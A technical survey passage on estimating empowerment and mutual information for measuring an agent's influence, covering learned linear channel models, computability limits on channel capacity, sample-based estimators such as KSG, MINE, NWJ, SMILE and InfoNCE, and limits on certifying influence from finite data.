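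*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) instead learns the channel from recorded behaviour. One neural network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and another does the same for each sequence of actions. A third takes the compressed starting observation and outputs a matrix that serves as F. The networks are trained to reconstruct the original observations and actions from their compressed versions, and to predict the compressed final observation by multiplying the matrix by the compressed actions. Water-filling then gives an empowerment estimate from the matrix, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximize it.

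They compared this method with variational estimators, which train a network to guess the actions from their outcome. All the methods assigned the highest empowerment to the centre of a box in which a ball could move freely. In the pendulum comparison, only the new method consistently trained an agent to balance. However, *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), which introduced one of the variational estimators, reports that its agent reliably swung a pendulum up, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the alternatives than it seems. Across ten training runs, the new method's average estimates also settled sooner and varied less.

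The method also worked from images. Given pairs of consecutive 64 × 64 pixel frames, it assigned high empowerment to the upright pendulum, and the agent learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it. A variational baseline did not assign high empowerment to the upright position. With a horizon of 64 steps, the agent also learned to keep Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, standing, but this result was compared only with random actions.

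These results support using the method to rank states, but not to measure empowerment in bits. The "ground truth" for the pendulum was itself a linear approximation over three steps, so agreement with it cannot reveal errors caused by linearization. The scale of the compressed observations is also arbitrary. If the network doubles them while the assumed noise stays the same, the estimate can rise by up to 1 bit per channel without any change in the agent's control. The published formula, like the one printed by Tiomkin and colleagues, also uses the gain σ where the capacity requires σ². In the example with gains of 2 and 1, this would give 0.82 bits instead of 1.17.

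*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear approximation to several agents. It linearizes the dynamics of the whole group and treats the other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. Each agent in turn allocates its power by water-filling, given the others' current allocations, and the process repeats until no allocation changes. The calculation uses the determinant form of the capacity, which handles the gains correctly.

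In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent maximized control over its own pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to reach the top and hold the other down. When the motors had similar strength, both pendulums could stand upright together, but each agent usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. If one agent instead maximized the other's empowerment, the other could reach the top even with a motor too weak to get there alone. In a simulated flock of 125 agents that would normally align, maximizing individual empowerment split the flock into two streams moving in opposite directions.

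The pendulum results show how one agent's pursuit of control can reduce another's, even though neither agent intends this. They also depend on treating the other agent as a source of random noise. For the robot that opens a door when a person knocks, this kind of calculation would leave out the control the person gains.

### Locks, passwords and breakage

A latch that gives way at 10 newtons does not move under a push of 1 newton. An agent that can push with 20 newtons has 1 bit of control over the door, but the sensitivity to small pushes is zero, so the linear estimate is also zero. The linear method also fails to distinguish the two agents in the locked room, one of whom has a key. On the path where both stand still, a slightly different movement has the same effect for each, so the method gives them equal empowerment at any horizon.

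Breakage can cause errors in the other direction. A vase tilts in proportion to a gentle push, and the linear model extends that proportion to pushes that would smash it. The model may therefore count many distinguishable angles where there would be one set of fragments, and miss the difference between a whole vase and a broken one.

Entering a password either opens an account or leaves it locked. Suppose one of a million six-digit codes opens the account and the agent knows which. Given a table with a row for every code, Blahut–Arimoto finds after a single update that the agent has 1 bit of control over whether the account is open or locked. A learned linear model would need the right code in its training data, and even then might not represent its effect. If the data contained every code once, a model that always predicted "still locked" would be wrong in one case out of a million, which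 adds almost nothing to its average error. A language model agent that runs commands faces many conditions like this, since a command fails without the necessary permission.

The learned version has some advantage over the derivative because it fits the effects of whatever actions the data contain, including large ones. The tests by Zhao and colleagues included abrupt contacts, since the ball's box has walls and Hopper lands on the ground, but neither test compared the estimate with an exact capacity in bits. A developer could make that comparison in a small simulated world with a latch or a code, where Blahut–Arimoto gives the correct capacity.

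### What no algorithm can compute

Some limits would remain even with unlimited computing time. Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2022) proved in *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* that no single algorithm can find an input distribution that achieves capacity for every channel with at least three inputs and two outputs. No algorithm can even guarantee an approximation with a total error in the probabilities below one half.

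The channel in their proof can be described with three actions. Action 1 always turns a lamp on, while actions 2 and 3 always turn it off. Any distribution that gives action 1 half of the probability is optimal, however it divides the rest. Now suppose action 3 has a tiny probability of turning the lamp on instead. The only optimal distribution then splits the probability equally between actions 1 and 2. If action 2 has the flaw instead, the only optimal distribution splits it equally between actions 1 and 3. A tiny change in the channel can therefore cause a large change in the optimal distribution, and an algorithm that reads the channel's probabilities to more and more decimal places can never rule out a flaw in the digits it has not yet read.

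This does not prevent anyone from computing empowerment, because the capacity hardly changes. If action 3 fails once in a thousand times and the agent uses actions 2 and 3 equally, the mutual information is 0.997 bits instead of 1. Boche and colleagues note that Blahut–Arimoto has a valid stopping rule for the capacity, but prove that no computable stopping rule exists for the input distribution. A developer should be careful about using the algorithm's final probabilities to decide which actions to restrict, because an action with zero probability may give the agent almost the same control as one with a probability of one half.

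For agents that react to what they observe, over an infinite horizon and in a world with memory, the relevant quantity is feedback capacity, the largest long-run average of directed information per step. Grigorescu, Boche and colleagues (2022), in *Capacity of Finite State Channels with Feedback*, proved that no algorithm can compute it for every channel with a finite number of internal states, even with two inputs, two outputs and two states. Majumdar (2026), in *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb*, states a related result, that no algorithm can always decide whether the feedback capacity of a channel with rational probabilities reaches a given threshold. Majumdar's proof relies on a construction that the paper refers to but does not contain, so the 2022 theorem is more secure.

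Majumdar gives an example that shows why finite-horizon calculations cannot determine long-run capacity. Two machines output 0 for the first 1,000 steps, regardless of their input. After that, one copies its input forever, and the other outputs coin flips. Their long-run capacities are 1 bit and 0 bits per step, but every calculation with a horizon of 1,000 steps or less gives zero for both. For any fixed horizon, a similar pair with a longer delay would also be indistinguishable.

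Many useful calculations remain possible despite this result. Majumdar points to exact methods for channels with special structure, and leaves open whether an algorithm could always distinguish capacities that differ by a fixed margin. For any finite horizon, the paper also gives a procedure that computes the value to any chosen accuracy. It evaluates every policy on a sufficiently fine grid and uses a bound on how much the value can change between grid points. The procedure is far too slow for practical use. With two actions and two observations, a policy for ten steps has a separate probability for each of 349,525 possible histories, so allowing only two values for each probability gives 2³⁴⁹⁵²⁵ policies. For the horizons that safety proposals use, the practical obstacle is the number of plans and policies to consider rather than computability.

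## Estimating mutual information from samples

Without a model of the dynamics, a developer has to estimate an agent's influence from samples, which are pairs of an action x and the outcome y that followed it. Mutual information depends on the underlying probabilities, which a finite sample never determines exactly. Every estimator therefore makes an assumption, which largely decides whether the estimate is too high or too low. Underestimates are a problem when the estimate is used to penalize influence, and overestimates are a problem when it is used to reward keeping people in control. All the estimators measure dependence, so the actions in the sample must be random, or the developer must rule out common causes in some other way.

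### Counting

The simplest method counts how often each action, outcome and combination occurs, and puts those frequencies into the definition of mutual information. Statisticians call the result the plug-in estimate:

$$\hat I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}\frac{n_{xy}}{N}\log_2\frac{N\,n_{xy}}{n_x\,n_y}$$

Here n_xy is the number of samples with action x and outcome y, n_x is the total number with action x, n_y is the total number with outcome y, and N is the sample size.

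Suppose someone tosses two unrelated coins twice. A quarter of the time, both coins land differently on the second toss than on the first, and the plug-in estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is zero. The average is therefore 0.25 bits, although the coins share no information. The estimate can never be negative, so errors in one direction cannot cancel errors in the other. For independent variables and large samples, the average error in nats is about

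$$\frac{(|X|-1)(|Y|-1)}{2N}$$

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of possible actions and outcomes. This follows from a standard test of independence. Its test statistic is 2N times the plug-in estimate, and for large samples that statistic averages (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) when the variables are independent.

With 10,000 samples, an agent with 16 actions, 100 possible outcomes and no influence scores 15 × 99 / 20,000 = 0.074 nats on average, or about 0.11 bits. The score varies by only about 0.004 bits between samples, so repeating the experiment gives nearly the same wrong answer. If the developer measures influence separately in ten starting states, dividing the 10,000 samples equally among them, the agent scores more than 1 bit in each state.

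The error can also reverse a ranking. A second agent with 16 actions has 0.05 bits of real influence over a switch with two positions. Its plug-in estimate is nearly correct because there are so few outcomes, and it therefore scores lower than the agent with no influence. Running the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the estimated frequencies would raise the scores further, since it finds the action probabilities that maximize the estimated information, including the part that comes from chance differences.

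Subtracting the expected error helps when every combination has several samples. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger noted in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004) that such corrections are the first terms of a series that diverges, and that the first term alone is often not enough. Continuous outcomes add a second problem because the developer has to sort them into bins. Wide bins discard information and lower the estimate, while narrow bins leave few samples in each and raise it. With many variables, no bin width works, since even ten bins for each of 12 variables make a trillion cells, nearly all of them empty.

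### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues avoided bins by letting the data set the resolution. Their method, called KSG after its authors' initials, takes each sample in turn and finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two samples is the difference between their actions or the difference between their outcomes, whichever is larger. The method then counts the n_x other samples whose actions are closer than that distance, and the n_y whose outcomes are. The estimate in nats is

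$$\hat I=\psi(k)+\psi(N)-\big\langle\psi(n_x+1)+\psi(n_y+1)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over all samples, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm except for small numbers.

Suppose N is 1,000 and k is 4, and that for one sample n_x is 50 and n_y is 20. If actions and outcomes were independent, about 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 other sample would be close to it in both action and outcome. Four are, so this sample contributes roughly log₂ 4 = 2 bits to the estimate. Using the digamma function instead of the logarithm gives 1.76 bits.

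KSG largely avoids the upward error of counting. For every pair of independent variables that Kraskov and colleagues tested, the estimate was zero to within about 0.001 nats. They conjectured that this holds for all independent variables but had no proof. They recommend setting k between 2 and 4 for most purposes, because a larger k reduces random variation but increases the systematic error. Identical values distort the neighbour counts, so Kraskov and colleagues add a little noise to break ties. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends nearest-neighbour estimation to the common case of an agent that picks from a list of actions and gets a continuous outcome.

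KSG understates strong dependence. Both counts are always at least k − 1, so the estimate can never exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), which is about 12 bits for 10,000 samples and k = 3. The number of samples KSG needs therefore grows exponentially with the true mutual information, as *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) proved. The error arises because KSG assumes that the samples have uniform density around each point. If the outcome follows the action almost exactly, the samples lie along a thin line, and a rectangle around a few neighbours is mostly empty. The estimator cannot detect structure finer than the distance between neighbouring samples. Gao and colleagues reduced the error by fitting a rotated rectangle along the line.

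High-dimensional data cause a separate failure, because even a sample's nearest neighbour is usually far away. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, report that the older methods often break down beyond about ten dimensions in total. The state of a robot with a few joints may stay within that limit, but camera images exceed it.

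### Training a critic

A critic is a neural network that scores how well an action and an outcome match. It learns from real pairs and shuffled pairs, in which each action comes with an outcome drawn at random from the other samples. If the critic can distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, actions and outcomes must share information.

A bound named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan turns the scores into a number. Let p be the distribution of real pairs and q the distribution of shuffled pairs, so that the mutual information is the KL divergence of p from q. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a short derivation. It uses the critic f to reweight the shuffled pairs, so that pairs with high scores become more common:

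$$r(x,y)=\frac{q(x,y)\,e^{f(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_q[e^f]}$$

The symbol E_q stands for an average over shuffled pairs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mutual information then splits into two parts:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\ln\frac{r}{q}\right]+D(p\,\|\,r)$$

The second part is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. Dropping it and substituting the definition of r leaves the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

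$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_q[e^f]$$

The device that copies a coin flip with a 10% error rate shows how the bound depends on the critic. Real pairs match 90% of the time and shuffled pairs match 50% of the time. A critic that scores a match at ln 2 and a mismatch at 0 gives a bound of 0.315 bits. The best critic scores each pair by the logarithm of its density ratio, which is its frequency among real pairs divided by its frequency among shuffled pairs. These scores are ln 1.8 for a match and ln 0.2 for a mismatch, and they give the true mutual information, 0.531 bits. An overconfident critic that scores a match at ln 2 and a mismatch at −10 ln 2 gives a bound of −0.10 bits.

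*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) introduced MINE, an estimator built on this bound. MINE draws a batch of real pairs, shuffles the outcomes to get a second batch, computes the bound from the network's scores on both batches, and adjusts the network to raise the bound. MINE and KSG both gave estimates almost indistinguishable from the true mutual information on pairs of one-dimensional Gaussian variables, but MINE was clearly more accurate on 20-dimensional variables.

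MINE's estimate from a finite sample can fall above or below the true mutual information. The logarithm of an average over a small batch tends to be too low, and MINE subtracts it, so the estimate tends to be too high. An imperfect critic biases the estimate downward. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, therefore describe the sampled value as neither an upper nor a lower bound. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) argues that MINE is unlikely to overestimate because it becomes a lower bound in the limit of large samples, but this gives little assurance when batches are small.

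Computing the estimate on the critic's training data creates a larger upward error. A flexible critic can memorize the real pairs in that data and give them huge scores. Shuffled pairs rarely match the memorized ones, so the estimate rises without limit even if the agent has no influence. Computing the final estimate on new pairs reveals the error, because the memorized scores no longer raise the estimate.

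For an agent, the choice of shuffled pairs needs particular care. The quantity of interest is usually the influence of the action given the starting state s. If the critic sees the state as well, and the developer shuffles outcomes across all starting states, the critic can succeed by noticing which outcomes usually follow which states. It then measures

$$I(S,A;S')=I(S;S')+I(A;S'\mid S)$$

where only the last term is the agent's influence. If the page a web agent starts on determines 6 bits about the next page and its action adds 0.5, the estimate tends towards 6.5. When the agent's policy is known, the developer can avoid this by keeping each starting state together with its outcome and drawing a new action from the policy for that state. The critic can then succeed only by detecting the effect of the action.

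### NWJ and SMILE

NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the logarithm that makes MINE's sampled value unreliable. Because ln z is never greater than z/e, replacing one with the other gives a lower bound that is looser but still valid:

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\frac{1}{e}\,\mathbb{E}_q[e^f]$$

Both terms are now plain averages, so with a fixed critic and new data, the estimate is at or below the true value on average. However, the critic's scores must now have the right overall level as well as the right differences between them. In the coin example, the critic with scores of ln 2 and 0 gives 0.10 bits under NWJ and 0.315 bits under Donsker–Varadhan.

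NWJ and MINE estimates both vary widely between batches when influence is large. Suppose an agent picks at random among 1,024 actions, each with its own outcome, so the true value is 10 bits. Each real pair is 1,024 times as common as it would be by chance, but on average only one shuffled pair in 1,024 matches an action with its own outcome. In about 88% of batches with 128 shuffled pairs, none matches, and NWJ with a perfect critic gives 11.4 bits. In about 11% of batches, exactly one matches, and the estimate is −0.1 bits. The average over all batches is exactly 10 bits, but an estimate from a single batch is unreliable.

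Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced SMILE to reduce this variation. It limits the influence of extreme scores on the second term of the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

$$\hat I_{\text{SMILE}}=\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_q\big[\text{clip}(e^f,\,e^{-\tau},\,e^{\tau})\big]$$

Clipping replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. A smaller τ lowers the estimate's variance. In Song and Ermon's tests on Gaussian variables, the variance of SMILE could be nearly a hundred times lower than that of NWJ, with a similar average error.

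The clipped formula is no longer a lower bound on mutual information. In the example with 1,024 actions, a perfect critic with τ = 5 and unlimited samples gives 12.7 bits instead of 10. Each matching pair should count for 1,024 in the second term, but clipping reduces this to 148, so the formula subtracts too little. Abdelaleem and colleagues also found that SMILE overestimated high values in their tests with Gaussian variables. Overestimates are safer than underestimates when the estimate is used as a penalty, but SMILE does not give a reliable upper bound, because a weak critic can still make the estimate too low.

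### InfoNCE and its ceiling

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, turned the critic's task into a multiple-choice question. Given an action and K outcomes from the same batch, the critic has to pick the outcome that the action actually led to. The resulting estimator is called InfoNCE:

$$\hat I_{\text{NCE}}=\log_2 K+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log_2\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(x_i,y_j)}}$$

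The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the correct outcome. If the critic assigns equal probability to all K outcomes, every fraction is 1/K and the estimate is zero. If it always assigns probability 1 to the correct outcome, the logarithm of every fraction is zero and the estimate is log₂ K. No probability can exceed 1, so this is the maximum. With a batch of 128, the estimate can't exceed 7 bits, however large the agent's true influence is.

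A penalty based on this estimate therefore stops increasing once the agent's influence reaches the ceiling. Doubling the batch raises the ceiling by only 1 bit but quadruples the number of pairs to score, so a ceiling of 20 bits needs a batch of about a million outcomes and a trillion scores. Poole and colleagues blend InfoNCE with NWJ to raise the ceiling to log₂(K/α), where α is between 0 and 1. With K = 128 and α = 0.01, the ceiling is 13.6 bits, but the estimate takes on some of NWJ's variation.

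InfoNCE also underestimates mutual information when the true value does not exceed the ceiling. Suppose there are four equally likely actions, each with its own outcome, so that the true value is 2 bits. In a batch of four, other samples often share the same outcome, and even a perfect critic cannot tell them apart. InfoNCE's average estimate is then 1.32 bits, rising to 1.97 with a batch of 64. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for the most that InfoNCE can reach, which is 1.19 bits for a true value of 2 bits and a batch of four. The average in the example is higher, so the formula cannot be a valid upper limit, although the paper is right that InfoNCE stays below the true value for any finite batch.

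Ryu and colleagues propose a remedy that does not depend on the formula. An InfoNCE critic learns density ratios only up to an unknown factor, because adding the same number to all the scores in one question multiplies every ratio by the same factor and does not change the answer. They add a "none of these" option and include questions for which it is correct, so the critic has to learn the ratios themselves. The average logarithm of the ratio over real pairs then estimates the mutual information directly. This version, InfoNCE-anchor, had much less bias in their tests and kept the low variance. It has no ceiling at log₂ K, but it is no longer a lower bound.

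### Guessing the action from the outcome

Critics treat both distributions as unknown. In an empowerment experiment, however, the developer often chooses how the agent picks its actions, so the entropy H(X) of the actions is known exactly. David Barber and Felix Agakov's 2003 bound makes use of this. A network q, called a decoder, looks at the outcome and assigns a probability to each action that might have caused it:

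$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;H(X)+\mathbb{E}_p[\log_2 q(x\mid y)]$$

The bound falls short of the true value by the average KL divergence between the correct probabilities and the decoder's. Suppose the agent picks uniformly among 16 actions, which gives an entropy of 4 bits. If the decoder always assigns probability 1/2 to the action the agent took, the estimate is 4 − 1 = 3 bits. If the decoder learns nothing and assigns each action probability 1/16, the estimate is zero.

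This has several advantages for estimating empowerment. The decoder needs no shuffled pairs and no average of exponentials, so it avoids the erratic behaviour of MINE and NWJ. The estimate cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, so it never credits an agent with more choices than it has. To measure influence from a given state, the decoder takes the starting state as an additional input, and the developer subtracts the logarithm of the policy's probability for the action:

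$$I(A;S'\mid S)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log_2\frac{q(a\mid s,s')}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right]$$

A poor decoder makes the estimate too low. If each of the 16 actions writes a different message to a file, and the decoder never learns to read the file, the estimate is zero although the true value is 4 bits. Long action sequences are also hard to decode, because the network has to assign probabilities to an enormous number of sequences. If the developer has to estimate the policy from recorded behaviour, an error in the estimated policy can push the mutual information estimate above the true value.

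Barber and Agakov also derived an upper bound, which needs the probabilities of outcomes instead of those of actions:

$$I(X;Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[D\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,q(y)\big)\big]$$

Here q(y) can be any distribution over outcomes, and the bound is exact when q(y) is the true distribution. Poole and colleagues show how to build q(y) from the other samples in the batch, without an extra network. The bound would suit a penalty well, but it requires knowing p(y|x), the dynamics of the environment. Methods such as CLUB replace p(y|x) with a learned model, and the resulting estimate is no longer automatically an upper bound.

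### Modelling the probabilities

Generative estimators learn to predict the data instead of learning to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. McAllester and Stratos train one model to predict outcomes without seeing the action, and another to predict them from the action. The estimate is the average improvement:

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{q(y_i\mid x_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

They call this a difference of entropies, because each model's average prediction loss estimates an entropy. On average, an imperfect model's loss exceeds the true entropy. Errors in the model that ignores the action therefore raise the estimate of mutual information, while errors in the other model lower it, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

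Batch size does not cap the method's estimates. On 128-dimensional Gaussian variables with a true value of 153 bits, it gave 150 bits, while InfoNCE gave 7. But the models had nearly the right form for these data, and McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator using the known true value. On real text, they estimated about 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and −2.4 bits between randomly paired ones.

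An error of that size hardly matters next to 120 bits, but it could hide most of the influences in the earlier examples. Suppose a web page has an entropy of 1,000 bits, and knowing the agent's action reduces this to 998. If one of the two models has a loss 0.5% too high and the other is perfect, the error is about 5 bits, more than twice the agent's influence. Predicting only the parts of the page that matter would reduce both entropies and therefore the error.

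Normalizing flows are neural networks that transform data in a way that can be exactly undone. Transforming the actions and the outcomes separately does not change their mutual information, so a flow can reshape each into a Gaussian distribution. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, describe versions that then use the formula for Gaussian variables:

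$$\hat I=\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\det\Sigma_X\,\det\Sigma_Y}{\det\Sigma_{XY}}$$

The Σ terms are the covariance matrices of the transformed actions, the transformed outcomes, and both together. For one action variable and one outcome variable with a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 1.20 bits.

The formula captures only the linear dependence that remains after the transformation. Suppose a machine moves by the amount the agent chooses, but a coin flip decides whether it moves in the chosen direction or the opposite one. The correlation is zero, so the estimate is zero, although the agent determines the size of every movement. If both transformed variables are exactly Gaussian, the formula gives a lower bound on the mutual information, because no distribution with the same covariances has a higher joint entropy than the Gaussian. Trained flows make the variables only approximately Gaussian,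 so the bound is not guaranteed in practice. Some versions replace the final Gaussian with a more flexible model, which can represent more kinds of dependence but makes the mutual information harder to compute.

Diffusion-based estimators start from the way image generators work. They add noise to the data gradually, and train a network to learn the score, which is the direction in which a noisy sample would become more probable fastest. MINDE compares the scores for real pairs, s^A, with those for independent pairs, s^B:

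$$I(X;Y)\approx\int_0^T\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g(t)^2}{2}\,\big\|s^A(z_t,t)-s^B(z_t,t)\big\|^2\right]dt$$

Here z_t is a real pair after noise has accumulated for a time t, and g(t) is the rate at which noise enters. If actions and outcomes are independent, the two sets of scores are equal at every noise level and the integral is zero. The more the action and outcome depend on each other, the more the scores differ. InfoBridge similarly compares the drifts, or average directions of movement, of two random processes. Its formula is exact if the networks learn the drifts perfectly, whereas MINDE's is approximate.

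Unlike critics, these methods do not saturate at high values. They also do not need the dependence to have a simple form, but they need enough data and computing to train a diffusion model. Abdelaleem and colleagues found such alternatives unreliable when there were no more samples than dimensions. Because the difference is squared, network errors cannot cancel when the true value is zero, so an agent with no influence tends to get a positive score, as it does with counting. When the true value is larger, the estimate can be too high or too low. When Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour, critic-based and diffusion-based estimators, each type was the most accurate in some settings.

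### The estimators compared

In the table, "on average" means that a single estimate can exceed the true value by chance, but the average over many new samples cannot, as long as the network stays fixed.

| Method | Usual error | What it needs | Bound in theory | Bound in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Too high, especially with weak influence and many outcomes | Several samples per combination | No | No |
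| KSG | Too low with strong dependence; unreliable in many dimensions | Few, mostly continuous variables | No | No |
| MINE | Too low with a weak critic, too high with small batches or reused data | Real and shuffled pairs | Lower | No |
| NWJ | Too low with a weak critic; erratic at high values | Real and shuffled pairs | Lower | Lower, on average |
| SMILE | Often too high at high values | Real and shuffled pairs, a clipping level | No | No |
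| InfoNCE | Too low; never above the logarithm of the batch size | Large batches | Lower | Lower, on average |
| Barber–Agakov (lower bound) | Too low with a weak decoder | Known action probabilities | Lower | Lower, on average |
| Difference of entropies | Either direction | Two accurate predictive models | No | No |
| Flows with the Gaussian formula | Too low if the remaining dependence is not Gaussian | Continuous variables | Lower, if the transformed variables are exactly Gaussian | No |
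| MINDE, InfoBridge | Too high near zero, otherwise either direction | Much data and computing | No | No |

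## What can and cannot be guaranteed from finite data

An estimate of an agent's influence is more useful in a safety argument if it comes with a guarantee, such as 99% confidence that the true value is at least 2 bits, or at most 4. Ideally the guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it holds whatever process produced the data. McAllester and Stratos proved that a distribution-free lower bound on mutual information cannot be large unless the sample is enormous. A developer needs an upper bound to show that an agent has little influence, but if there are enough possible actions and outcomes, random samples alone support no useful upper bound. Developers can often avoid both problems because they know or control how the agent chooses its actions.

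### How large a lower bound can be

Let B be any procedure that takes N independent samples of a pair (X, Y) and returns a number. Suppose that for every possible distribution of the pair, this number is no greater than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 0.99. According to the theorem, for every distribution and any N of at least 50,

$$B \le 2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

with a probability of at least 0.96. A thousand samples therefore almost never certify more than 27 bits, and a million almost never certify more than 47. Doubling the sample adds only 2 bits. The 120 bits that McAllester and Stratos estimated between related news articles may well be right, but certifying that much would take about 10¹⁷ pairs of articles.

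The limit applies to every possible estimator. Suppose an agent writes a random 1,000-bit message to a file that stores it perfectly, so the agent has 1,000 bits of influence. In a second world, the agent picks only from a secret, random list of 10 million messages, so its influence is at most log₂ 10,000,000, or 23.3 bits. A developer who collects 1,000 samples in the second world has a 95% chance of seeing no message twice, and a sample without repeats looks exactly like one from the first world. A lower bound that is valid with 99% confidence must be at most 23.3 bits at least 99% of the time in the second world, so it must also be at most 23.3 bits about 99% of the time in the first, where the true value is 1,000 bits.

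McAllester and Stratos apply this idea to any distribution. They keep the probabilities of the most common outcomes and spread the remaining probability evenly over a limited set of rare ones. The set is small enough to keep the entropy low, which also keeps mutual information low, because mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable. The set is also large enough that a sample will rarely contain the same rare outcome twice. Their proof covers only procedures based on how often outcomes repeat, but drawing the set at random, as in the example, extends the argument to procedures that use the outcomes themselves.

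With a critic, the problem is rare events. A shuffled pair with a probability of 1/N is missing from a sample of N shuffled pairs at least a quarter of the time. If the critic's scores range from 0 to F, one such pair could add e^F/N to the average inside the Donsker–Varadhan bound. A lower bound that allows for this possibility cannot exceed

$$F-\ln\frac{e^F}{N}=\ln N$$

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for any lower bound on the KL divergence between two unknown distributions, given N samples from each. The limit for mutual information can be twice as high because N real pairs can be recombined into about N² shuffled pairs.

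McAllester and Stratos found an error in a theorem that Belghazi and colleagues published with MINE. The theorem seemed to contradict the results above because the number of samples it required grew only polynomially. Its proof applied an inequality for averages of bounded quantities, but used the range of the critic's scores instead of the range of their exponentials. After correction, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the largest score.

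### The variance of MINE and NWJ

A developer who doesn't need a guarantee still faces a related problem with two of the estimators. Song and Ermon proved that even with a perfect critic, the variance of an NWJ estimate from n shuffled pairs satisfies

$$\text{Var} \ge \frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

where I is the true mutual information in nats. The same limit holds for MINE when n is large. If I is 10 nats and n is 10,000, the standard deviation is at least 1.5 nats. At 20 nats it is at least 220, so the estimate is worthless. The earlier example with 1,024 actions and 128 shuffled pairs meets the limit exactly, with a standard deviation of 2.8 nats, or 4.1 bits.

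Neither result is much of an obstacle when influence is small. For a true value of 0.1 nats and 10,000 shuffled pairs, the limit on the standard deviation is only 0.003 nats. A fraction of a bit is also far below the 27 bits that a thousand samples could in principle certify. The two results are therefore much less of a problem for an alarm meant to detect an extra half a bit of influence than for a penalty that must distinguish 100 bits from 200.

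### Knowing how the actions were chosen

*Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang et al., 2023) points out that the exponential sample requirement applies when the probabilities of both variables are unknown. In an experiment on an agent, the developer may know the action probabilities because they chose them.

If the developer generated the earlier 1,000-bit messages with a random number generator, their entropy is known to be 1,000 bits. Suppose a decoder reads 1,000 files and reproduces every message. The developer can then be 99% confident that its error rate is below 0.46%. Fano's inequality, which limits the uncertainty about a message in terms of the decoder's error rate, leaves at most 4.7 bits of uncertainty, so the agent's influence is at least 995 bits. Without knowing how the messages were chosen, the developer could not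 rule out the secret list and could have certified at most 27 bits from the same thousand samples.

If the probability of each outcome given each action is also known, Brekelmans and colleagues can compute upper bounds as well as lower ones. They obtained tight bounds on large values for image-generating neural networks, where both sets of probabilities are available. Doing this for an agent would require a simulator that can calculate the probability of an outcome, but most simulators can only sample outcomes.

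### Why low influence is hard to certify

Suppose an agent's action is a random 40-bit string, and a fixed table assigns each of the 2⁴⁰ strings its own 40-bit outcome, in no discernible order. The action completely determines the outcome, so the mutual information is 40 bits. In a sample of 1,000 action-outcome pairs, the chance that any action occurs twice is less than one in two million. Without a repeat, the sample looks like a list of unrelated strings, as it would if the outcome were independent of the action.

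An upper bound that is valid for every such table must be at least 40 bits in 99% of samples, so it must also be at least 40 bits about 99% of the time for an agent with no influence. A 40-bit action can never carry more than 40 bits, so the developer already knew this limit before collecting any data.

*Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests* (Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. An independence test is valid if it wrongly reports dependence at most, say, 5% of the time. When the variables can take infinitely many values, for any valid test and any sample size there is a dependence of a given strength that the test detects barely more than 5% of the time. But for each such dependence, another valid test would detect it from a moderate sample. The problem is hard because the tester doesn't know which pattern to look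 for; a developer with a copy of the lookup table could confirm the dependence from a single sample.

Berrett and colleagues restore the power of their test by assuming that the dependence is smooth, which roughly means that slightly different actions have slightly different effects. This assumption is reasonable for a robot arm pushing a box across a table, but poor for passwords or program code, where changing one character can completely change the effect.

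### When the starting state matters

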